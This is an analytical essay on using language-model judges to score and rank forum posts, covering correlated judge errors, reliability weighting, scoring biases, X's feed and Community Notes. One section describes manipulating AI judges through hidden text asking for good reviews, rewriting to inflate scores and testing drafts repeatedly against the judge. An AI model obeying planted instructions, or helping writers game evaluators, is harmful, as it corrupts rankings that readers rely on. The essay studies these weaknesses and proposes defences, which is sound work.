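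The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer. The models' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

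Two other reading tasks gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and a task of choosing the better of two chatbot replies gave 1.99. The best single model beat the panel on all three, but a forum would need to know the right answers to identify that model.

Correlated errors also make unanimous agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer for 319 of the sentence pairs, and 9% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Strongly correlated advisers were all wrong in about 1.5% of cases, roughly 300,000 times as often as independent ones.

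Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The judges picked the better reply in 1,133 pairs with trusted answers. Their errors correlated at 0.206 on average, which makes the ten worth 3.51 votes. Hossain and colleagues then compared several panels on the same 400 pairs, using one prompt per model:

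| Panel | Judges | Correlation between errors | Effective votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate, because its members were much better judges. The effective number of votes measures how independent a panel's votes are, so it can't show which of two panels is more accurate. On a second dataset, where the leading models were only slightly better than the small ones, the panel of eleven did best.

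The strong models made fewer errors but shared more of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models, found the same pattern even among models with different designs and developers. On one of its datasets, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

### Changing the model family or the prompt

In Kohli's main test, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different families (about 0.39) than between models from the same family (about 0.44). The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.93.

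Changing the prompt didn't help either. Rewording it or reversing the order of the answers left the panel worth 2.15 to 2.17 votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced that to 1.94. Hossain and colleagues also found no benefit from mixing two styles of prompt. In their tests, judges from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than judges from different families on one dataset and more on another.

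Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. A forum that can afford a few more judges should therefore probably add new families before new prompts.

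Combining more runs of the same model removes only its random noise. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Repeated runs of one model varied almost independently, but different models' average errors on the same question correlated at about 0.65. Taking the median instead of the mean doesn't remove these shared errors, because the median is wrong whenever most of the models make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a model called Decider was confidently wrong, and the median of three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 73 of them.

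### Hard texts and shared blind spots

Models' errors can also coincide because some posts are harder than others. Suppose each model is right about 95% of easy posts and 55% of hard ones, and half the posts are hard. Even if the models err independently on each post, their errors will correlate at 0.21 across all posts. By the formula, any panel of such models has fewer than five effective votes. Yet the majority of a large enough panel would be right about nearly every post, since 55% is better than chance. But if each model is right about only 30% of the hard posts, enlarging the panel makes its majority more likely to be wrong about them.

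Zinner (2026) argues in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* that difficulty explains most joint failures. Across 27,842 test items, the typical agreement between models fell from 0.498 to −0.018 after adjustment for difficulty. But such adjustments infer an item's difficulty from how the models did on it, so a text that misleads every model counts as hard.

Difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall on any dataset. Even on items that people found easy, the nine models together were worth only 2.67 votes. Models therefore seem to share some errors that readers could correct.

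### Eight models on 1,404 conference papers

Judging pairs of sentences is very different from judging a long post. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025, then compared the results with the conferences' records.

A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human reviewer's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. The eight reviews combined missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

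Conference reviewers usually read the authors' reply and discuss the paper before a senior researcher decides. When the models went through these stages, they kept their shared errors. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to people's. Nine models then made the final decisions, and all nine contradicted the conference on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews and on 5.8% when given human reviews.

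Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, which included using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores.

This study judges the models against human opinion, which may overstate their failings. In the main count of missed weaknesses, the models get no credit for real flaws that only they noticed. A case where all eight models rightly disagree with the reviewers also counts as a shared error. The panel may still be worth having because AI reviews cost so little, but a fifth model would probably add little for a forum that already uses three or four.

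### Weighting judges by reliability

A plain average gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. If a forum knows how often each judge is right, it could use the log-odds weights described earlier for human voters. Other methods estimate reliability from the judges' scores alone.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, assumes that each text has a hidden quality θ and that the chance of a judge giving it a score of at least m is

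1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − β)))

where β depends on m and on how strict the judge is. The judge's sensitivity, α, measures how sharply the scores rise with quality. A program looks for the qualities, sensitivities and strictness levels that best explain all the scores together. Each judge's influence is then roughly proportional to α².

Suppose two judges with a sensitivity of 2 each score a post 7, and a third with a sensitivity of 0.5 scores it 2. The weights are about 4, 4 and 0.25, so the combined score is about 6.8, compared with a plain average of 5.3.

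Ahn tested the method with five judges on news summaries, chatbot replies and translations. Compared with the plain average, weighting raised the rank correlation with human ratings by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.010 respectively. The gain was only 0.005 for a more even panel of 14 judges. It was much larger when Ahn added judges that gave random scores, which hurt the plain average but hardly affected the weighted one. Weighting is therefore most useful as protection against a bad judge.

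Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do something similar for pairwise comparisons. They extend the Bradley-Terry model so that a judge prefers A to B with odds of

(s_A / s_B)^γ

where γ is the judge's sensitivity. If A is twice as strong as B, a judge with γ = 2 prefers A by 4 to 1, while a judge with γ = 0 picks at random. Xu and colleagues caution that γ describes how clearly a judge follows the ranking that the method has learned, "not as a measure of objective correctness".

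Like the Dawid-Skene method, both of these underrate a judge who is the only one to notice an error. Weighting also can't remove an error that every judge makes, because every weighted average contains it. For the same reason, using several models to estimate voters' expertise would remove only the prejudices that the models don't share.

Weights based on known answers didn't help much in Kohli's tests. The methods that gave stable results, including one that weighted judges by their measured accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. On the main task, the Dawid-Skene method did worse than a simple majority vote. Hossain and colleagues tried discounting agreement between judges with correlated errors, but this didn't beat a simple majority vote on any of eight fact-checking datasets.

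*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reports a larger gain. Fifteen models gave probabilities for forecasting questions, and a regression fitted to 160 questions with known outcomes combined them. On 94 later questions, the combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average. The regression tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were unlike the others', and these weren't generally the most accurate models.

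But answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The plain average did worse than that, and the regression did barely better. Much of the gain may have come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%. A formula using only two of the models scored 0.243, and it can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%.

### Adding models to human votes

Adding people to a panel of models can help more than adding another model, because people make different mistakes than models do. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to spot AI-generated images of legal evidence. The models tended to get the same images right, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models, compared with only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups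 of people and models did better than groups of only people or only models.

The benefit depends on how much weight the models get. Suppose nine readers have r = 0.1, the models have r = 0.391, the readers and models are all equally accurate, and the readers' errors are unrelated to the models'.

| Who votes | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| Nine readers | 5.0 |
| Nine readers and nine models, one vote each | 6.1 |
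| Nine readers and nine models, with the models sharing 30% of the weight | 7.2 |
| Nine readers and 90 models, one vote each | 3.0 |

Adding 90 models is worse than adding none, because they outvote the readers even though their scores are mostly the same. The models' best share of the total weight is 2.18/(2.18 + 5), or 30%. The real gain would be smaller, since people and models share some errors. A forum should therefore fix the total weight of its models in advance, so that adding another model doesn't reduce the readers' influence. It should also combine votes and scores only if they measure the same thing, since votes from readers who enjoyed a post can't correct a mistaken truth score.

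To estimate r, a forum could have specialists score about 200 posts, subtract their scores from each model's, and correlate one model's differences with another's. Noise in the specialists' scores will make r look too high, because the same noise enters every model's differences. If that noise is as large as the models' own errors, models with independent errors will seem to have r = 0.5. Averaging several specialists' scores for each post reduces the noise.

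Readers' votes may also become less independent as more people consult models. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) suggests that human reviews of the same paper have already become less independent in both content and wording, though it doesn't establish how much language models contributed. If readers asked chatbots about a post before voting and r rose from 0.1 to 0.3, nine readers would be worth 2.6 independent votes instead of 5. A forum can hide its own model scores until a reader has voted, but it can't stop readers from asking a chatbot.

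## Bias and manipulation

A judge model is biased when its score depends on something that shouldn't count, such as the author's name. The usual test is to change only that feature and have the model score the text again. If the school-meals post gets 6 for truth under an unknown name and 7 under a famous one, the famous name raised the score by a point. Whether a feature should count depends on the criterion. For example, clear writing should raise a text's score for readability but not for truth.

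Models can also be too generous or too harsh overall. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference. Four models accepted nearly all of them, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted almost two thirds, although the conference itself had accepted under 25%. In Hamroun's test, by contrast, three quarters of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection for articles that leading journals had already published. Biases that favour some posts over others matter more for a ranking than overall generosity or harshness.

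### Length and fluency

Language models tend to give longer papers higher scores. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, had four models rate economics papers from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). Scores rose with length up to about 23,000 words and then fell. The curve fitted to GPT-4o mini's scores gives a 10,000-word paper about 0.3 points more than a 5,000-word paper from a journal of similar rank. Some of that difference may be deserved, because a longer paper has room for more checks. A forum could isolate the bias by padding some posts with sentences that add nothing.

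Fluency is easier to test, because a program can reword a text without changing its meaning. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) did this with 674 human peer reviews, producing 4,044 rewrites, and ran 29 automated measures of review quality on them. Many of the measures partly reflected polish rather than quality.

Models probably learn to favor polished writing from their training texts, where careful writing and careful thinking often go together. Polish was once a fair clue to the effort behind a text, but it is a much worse one now that a writer can have a model polish a draft for a few cents.

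### Preference for model-written text

A judge model may favour prose that resembles its own. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 conference papers, then compared judges' scores before and after. GPT judges tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, which fits a preference for their own family's style, but Claude's scores also rose more often than they fell.

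Pataranutaporn and colleagues included 120 papers written entirely by models. Three of the four judges rated these about the same as human papers from the lower-ranked journals, or slightly lower. GPT-4o mini rated them about half a point higher than papers from the top 25 journals, after an adjustment for length. The adjustment matters a lot because the model-written papers averaged about 1,400 words, while the whole sample averaged over 12,000. Nearly every judge gave its highest ratings to papers by Claude, so a preference for one's own style can't fully explain the ratings.

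King and Worthington's main judge of AI and human reviews was itself a model, so any taste that models share could have affected their result. Li cites Baumann and colleagues for the objection that AIs think alike. In their sample, AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with human scores. But the scores of two human reviewers of the same paper correlated at only about 0.14, so AI scores matched human scores about as well as human scores matched each other. The 0.49 is better evidence of a shared taste. Li also cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

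A model that favours AI prose can still give lower scores to papers labelled as largely an AI agent's work, as some of the AI reviewers in Leysen and colleagues' test did.

### Author prestige

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also put new names and institutions on 330 papers and compared the scores with those for the same papers without names. GPT-4o mini added 0.39 points for famous male economists, 0.29 for famous female economists and about 0.1 for invented names. The increase for famous men is larger than the 0.30-point gap between papers from the top 25 journals and those from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma and LLaMA also favoured famous names. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear effect of fame but favoured MIT.

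Alharbi's August 2026 audit found almost no bias toward prestigious institutions. Qwen2.5-VL gave 165 machine-learning papers an average score of 7.43 without names, 7.44 with prestigious institutions and 7.38 with obscure ones. Pixtral-Large's averages were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

Two other studies help explain the difference. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 252 machine-learning papers under the names of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rate ten articles from the physical, biological and social sciences that they attributed to Harvard, Stanford or a less prestigious public university in the same state.

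The table puts the effect of institutions on a common ten-point scale. The economics scale has five steps instead of nine, so its effects are multiplied by 1.8. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report how often one group of universities got the higher rating, and their effect is calculated as if unequal ratings differed by one point.

| Study | Field | Model | Advantage of a strong institution |
|---|---|---|---|
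| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Economics | GPT-4o mini | 0.30 |
| | | Three others | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-4o mini | 0.09 |
| | | Eight others | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| Howell and colleagues | Three fields | GPT-4o mini | At most 0.1 |
| Alharbi | Machine learning | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.06 |
| | | Pixtral-Large | 0.05 |

The choice of model can't fully explain the differences between the studies, because GPT-4o mini gave quite different results in three of them. The field may matter. When Howell and colleagues had the model act as an editor, a less prestigious university lowered a paper's score by 1.7% in the social sciences and 0.5% in the physical sciences. But they had only three or four papers per field. The economics prompt also asked whether the paper belonged in a top-five journal, which may have led the model to take into account who usually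 publishes there.

Alharbi's design also left out the strongest cue, famous names, and changed institutions instead. Its obscure institutions were fictitious, so they had no bad reputation that could lower the scores. The two models barely responded to quality either. From the text alone, their average scores for clear rejects and clear accepts all fell between 7.0 and 7.2. Models that hardly distinguish good papers from bad ones may also miss other differences, so the audit provides little evidence about more discerning models. All the models in the table are from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

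Whole-number scores can hide a small bias. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared strong and weak universities, Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same rating in 94% of comparisons. But when they calculated expected ratings from the token probabilities, the strong university was rated higher in 69% of comparisons and the weak one in 27%. Many of those differences may be tiny, since a gap of 0.01 points was enough to count.

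The same models tended to rate a paper higher when its author was a senior researcher instead of an undergraduate, or had 100 publications at leading venues instead of none. This is plainly a bias when a model scores content, but less clearly one when it estimates how much a voter knows, because experience is some evidence of knowledge.

Human reviewers can be more biased than language models. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an experiment by Huber and colleagues, who sent reviewers a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Reviewers recommended rejection 23% of the time when they saw only the laureate's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the co-author's name.

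### What hiding the name can fix

A forum can hide an author's name from a judge model by leaving it out of the prompt. This should work better than telling the model to ignore the name. Howell and colleagues cite research in which instructions to be fair produced only superficial or unstable improvements.

The model may still recognize the text. GPT-4o mini named the real authors of six of the ten articles in Howell and colleagues' study. The articles came out after its training data ended, but earlier drafts and news coverage had revealed who wrote them. Howell and colleagues changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name any of the authors. A forum could run the same check by asking its judge model to guess who wrote each anonymous post. Regular contributors with years of writing online are probably easy to identify.

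Removing every clue to an author's identity can also remove information that a rater needs. Alharbi took out acknowledgements and reference lists as well as names, but a forum that removed references would make its novelty checks worse. The author's identity is also sometimes evidence. If the school-meals post says "I entered the data for this trial", it matters whether the author did. The forum could score the argument without the name and verify that claim separately.

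Anonymity also does not remove advantages already in the text. An author with a research assistant, a professional editor or English as a first language may still produce a post that the model rates higher.

### Political slant

A model might favour one political side because of the texts it learned from or the people who rated its answers during training. None of the experiments above varied the politics of a text, so they do not measure the size of this bias.

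A forum could measure a language model's political bias by having it rate two versions of the same post. Both would describe a school-meals trial with identical methods and an equally large effect, but the meals would help in one version and do harm in the other. The two versions should get the same score for reasoning, but not necessarily for truth, because other trials may make one result more likely. The test would need many topics, since a gap on one topic could come from something other than politics.

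### Raising a score without improving the post

The crudest way to manipulate a judge model is to address it directly, for instance with hidden text that asks for a good review. Baumann and colleagues note that scientists have tried this and that most conferences forbid it. A forum can remove hidden text before it sends a post to the judge. Visible instructions are harder to remove automatically, because a post about AI may legitimately quote some, but readers can notice and report them.

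Rewriting a post to raise its score from a model judge is much harder to police. Baumann and colleagues had a model revise each paper using its AI review, without new experiments or human checks, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and judge. The rewrites added hedges such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust". Some also added interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

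*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports larger gains from rephrasing only the abstract. The strongest version raised ratings by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini, also on a ten-point scale. It worked without knowledge of the reviewing model, also raised the scores for soundness and significance, and was hard to tell from ordinary editing.

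Such gains matter more when scores are close together. If a forum's scores have a standard deviation of half a point, an extra 0.45 points moves an average post to about the 82nd percentile.

A forum should welcome rewriting that makes posts clearer. But if rewriting raises a post's truth score without changing its claims or evidence, the score is measuring something other than truth.

### Testing drafts on the judge

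A writer who can use the forum's judge model can revise a post until its score goes up. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) simulated this with 984 computational linguistics papers. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, edited it in response and reviewed it again, for ten rounds.

| Edits allowed | Score rose | Same | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scored again) | 27% | 45% | 28% |
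| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Prompt based on Baumann and colleagues' | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Anything, including made-up results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

The other rows need to be compared with the first, because 36% of scores rose with cosmetic edits, but 27% rose with no edits. The net effect was statistically clear but small.

Letting the editing model invent results didn't help more. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that such edits introduced inconsistencies that the reviewing model detected, or that the editing model's safeguards kept it from inventing much.

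Hatzel and colleagues tested a prompt based on Baumann and colleagues' work and found no significant effect at their unusually strict threshold of p < 0.001 (p = 0.012). They had also removed instructions that might lead to more than cosmetic changes, and they used a different model, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the 0.45-point gain. Together, the two studies suggest that cosmetic rewriting helps, by an amount that depends heavily on the judge and the prompt.

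Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts can raise a post's score even if each edit is random. Suppose a writer makes ten versions of a post that differ only in wording, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The best of the ten will score about 1.54 standard deviations, or 1.1 points, above the average. If half the variance is noise between runs, about half of that gain, or 0.5 points, will remain when the forum scores the post again, because it comes from wording that the model consistently scores higher.

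The forum should therefore always rescore the final text instead of accepting a score from an earlier run. It could also keep its prompt private or limit how often people can test drafts. These measures would make this kind of search harder but wouldn't stop general polishing, since Gal's method worked without knowledge of the judge.

There is much less evidence on defences than on attacks. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test how easily a system can be manipulated before they use it, and Hatzel and colleagues urge caution, but neither study measured how much a defence reduces the gains from manipulation. A model could restate every post in the same plain style, and the restatements could be scored instead of the originals. This should remove much of the advantage of polished writing, but it might also omit the detail that reveals an error.

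### When writers aim at the score

Hatzel and colleagues connect these results to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A score can be useful at first because the features the judge rewards usually accompany quality, but writers then learn to supply those features without the quality.

The damage depends on how much writers differ in how far they go. If everyone gains 0.45 points, the order of the posts stays the same. But suppose some writers tune their posts heavily and others don't, and this has nothing to do with quality. The score's correlation with quality becomes

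new correlation = old correlation / √(1 + g²/s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores beforehand and g is the standard deviation of the gains from tuning. If the correlation was 0.6 and g equals s, it falls to 0.42.

It falls further if weak posts gain the most, and some evidence suggests that they do. After cosmetic edits, scores rose for 42% of the papers that the conference had rejected and fell for 19%, compared with 33% and 24% of accepted papers. Gal reports a success rate of about 38% overall and over 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had first recommended rejecting. Gal's comparison is less reliable because some papers get a low first score by chance and would score higher on a second reading even without edits.

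A forum that compared its model's ratings with experts' ratings only before launch would miss this decline. To detect it, the forum would need experts to rate recent posts by people who knew the model would score them.

### One judge and many writers

Human reviewers have biases too, but Baumann and colleagues argue that these differ from person to person, so they partly cancel out and a trick that works on one reviewer may fail on another. When one model scores everything, its biases affect every post, and every writer has the same incentive to cater to them. Using several models helps less than it might, because they share many errors.

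As a result, writing could become more alike. Baumann and colleagues used text embeddings to compare the abstracts and introductions of their 60 papers. The average similarity between two papers rose 6.5% after rewriting, from 0.497 to 0.529. Embeddings reflect wording as well as content, so the papers may have converged in style more than in ideas. The rewriting was also fully automatic, and a writer who chooses among a model's suggestions should lose less variety.

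Models' feedback is also repetitive. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews each appeared in reviews of under 1%. Writers who get the same questions may add the same paragraphs to their papers.

There is larger-scale evidence that peer reviews are becoming more similar, though not that the papers themselves are. *Twice-Told Critiques* measures the overlap between two reviews of a paper by dividing the number of problems they share by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises seven problems, another raises nine and they share one, the overlap is 1/7, or 14%. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12.

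Reviews that a detector flagged as written or edited by a model overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged reviews of the same paper. Shared style explains little of this difference, because overlap rose by less than one point when a model polished or rewrote older human reviews. But overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used models in ways that the detector missed, or something else may have changed.

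A forum that introduces a judge model could look for a similar change in its posts. Posts might become more alike anyway as more people write with chatbots, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The forum could instead leave a random half of its topics unscored for a year and check whether posts on the scored topics converged faster.

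## Using scores and vote weights in a ranking

A forum that scores posts on truth, significance and novelty needs a rule for combining the scores into one ranking. This rule can decide which post comes first, even when nobody disputes the scores.

### Combining the criteria

| Post | Truth | Significance | Novelty | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold claim, probably false | 2 | 9 | 9 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
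| Solid post | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Clear explanation of a known idea | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

The ordinary mean ranks the bold claim above the solid post, because high scores for significance and novelty make up for the low score for truth. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, which for the bold claim is ∛(2 × 9 × 9) ≈ 5.5. A single low score reduces the geometric mean much more, so the solid post ranks higher.

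But the geometric mean treats all three criteria alike, so the clear explanation also drops to 5.5. A post that is true, important and familiar may be exactly what a newcomer needs. The forum could give truth half the weight and the other two criteria a quarter each:

score = truth^½ × significance^¼ × novelty^¼

The solid post then gets 6.5, the explanation 6.2 and the bold claim 4.2.

Rankings by geometric mean also depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 10, a post with scores of 2, 9 and 9 narrowly beats one with 5, 5 and 6 (5.5 to 5.3). If the forum relabels the same scale 0 to 9, every score falls by one and the second post wins (4.3 to 4.0). Relabeling the scale this way doesn't change a ranking by ordinary mean.

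Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. Suppose truth scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and novelty scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Novelty then contributes 16 times as much variance to the mean as truth does, so it largely determines the order. Dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation makes the contributions equal. But if truth scores are close together because the judge model can't tell the posts apart, dividing mostly magnifies noise.

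A simpler rule is to keep posts with a truth score below 4 off the front page and rank the rest by significance and novelty. Under this rule, novelty can't make up for a low truth score, but a small scoring error near the cutoff can wrongly exclude a post or let one through. A person should check posts that score close to 4.

### Letting votes replace the model's score

A model can score a post before anyone has read it. The forum can treat this score as a starting estimate that votes gradually replace:

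score = (m × s + n × v) / (m + n)

Here s is the model's score, v is the readers' average rating, n is the number of ratings and m is the number of ratings the model's score counts as. Suppose s = 7, m = 10 and readers give the post an average of 4. The post's score starts at 7 and falls to 6.0 after five ratings, 5.5 after ten and 4.5 after fifty.

The forum can estimate m from old posts with many ratings. If readers' errors are independent,

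m = (variance of one reader's ratings around the shared opinion) / (average squared error of the model)

If a reader is typically off by 2 points and the model by 1, m is 4. In the essay contest, the models' score was worth about six readers under one assumption and fewer than two under another, so setting m to 10 would have given their score too much weight.

Karma can't serve as v because it is a total, not an average. The forum could use the share of votes that are upvotes as v and have the model predict it. If readers copy one another, n should be the effective number of votes. With a correlation of 0.1 between readers' errors, fifty votes are equivalent to 8.5 independent ones.

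The formula also depends on readers seeing the post. Suppose the model gives a post 3 but readers would give it 8. With m = 10, the post needs 15 ratings to reach a score of 6. If a starting score of 3 keeps it off every list, it may never get those ratings to correct the model's mistake. The forum therefore has to show some low-scored posts.

### X's feed

X, the social network, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed. In the description that accompanies the May 2026 release, X (2026) explains that one model predicts how likely each user is to react to each post in various ways. The feed then ranks posts by

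score = Σ(weight × probability of the reaction)

Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2.

X based this model on the design of its language model Grok, but the model learns from what users have liked, shared and ignored and doesn't judge a post's argument. codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a walkthrough of the January release, notes that quoting a post counts in its favour even when the user is attacking it. The January code also lowers the scores of posts by accounts the user doesn't follow, and of further posts by an author who already has one in the feed.

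According to Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a separate service uses Grok to attach a quality score, a "slop" score, topic labels and other fields to posts. It also scores replies from 0 to 3 in the context of the conversation.

The May code doesn't show whether the quality and slop scores change a post's place in the feed. X also left out the prompts, so outsiders can't tell what Grok counts as quality or slop. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called an earlier release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

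In *Demoted, but not labelled*, onyxdigital interprets the code in the August release as setting a reply's ranking score to zero when a model gives the reply a score of 0. This check applies in conversations where the original author, or the person receiving the reply, has more than 15,000 followers. According to a comment in the code, X withholds the prompts to make the system harder to game.

X's feed therefore shows that a large platform can use predicted reactions alongside a language model's judgements, but it provides no evidence that the quality scores improve what people read.

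### Community Notes and bridging

In Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to misleading posts, both people and models can write notes, but only people rate them. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful.

The system uses bridging, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree instead of total approval. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula for predicting user u's rating of note n:

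rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ is the average of all ratings, i_u is how generous the user is, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note. A program infers these viewpoints from past ratings, and they mostly track left and right in politics. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold for showing a note as i_n ≥ 0.4, though the live system adds further checks.

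Suppose μ is 0.2, everyone is equally generous, and 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have −1.

| Note | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Average overall | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bridging | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The one-sided note has the higher average rating, but X doesn't show it because the formula attributes much of its support to the raters' viewpoints. Adding more raters from the larger side wouldn't get the note shown.

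The real calculation also pulls i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, write the estimate as

i_n = (sum of ratings after removing μ, i_u and f_u × f_n) / (number of ratings + λ)

This is the same rule as the one for mixing scores and votes, with a starting estimate of zero that counts as much as λ ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X can show it.

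Bridging doesn't prevent organized voting. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that lost its helpful status about a day after a Telegram channel asked its over 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. Goyal and colleagues point to a related weakness in how the system handles new raters, who start with a viewpoint of zero. It treats a new partisan as neutral until it has enough of their ratings to estimate their viewpoint.

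### How model-written notes have done

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Three evaluations have since compared AI-written notes with human-written ones, and the AI notes did better in some of the simplest comparisons and worse in others.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Most notes never got enough suitable ratings for a verdict. Among those that did, raters found 88.8% of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes.

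Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes.

The choice of posts probably explains much of this difference. AI writers could write only about posts that enough users had flagged, while people could write about any post. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's sample were twice as likely to appear as human notes in general, so R Street Institute's comparison probably makes the AI writers look better than they are.

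Li and Bakker's raw comparison has the opposite problem. Their AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, so when a post had both human and AI notes, the human note usually came first. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

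AI notes also got better individual ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, their advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters who criticized a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if AI had written it (36.6% vs. 25.7%), often because the model had corrected a joke or an opinion.

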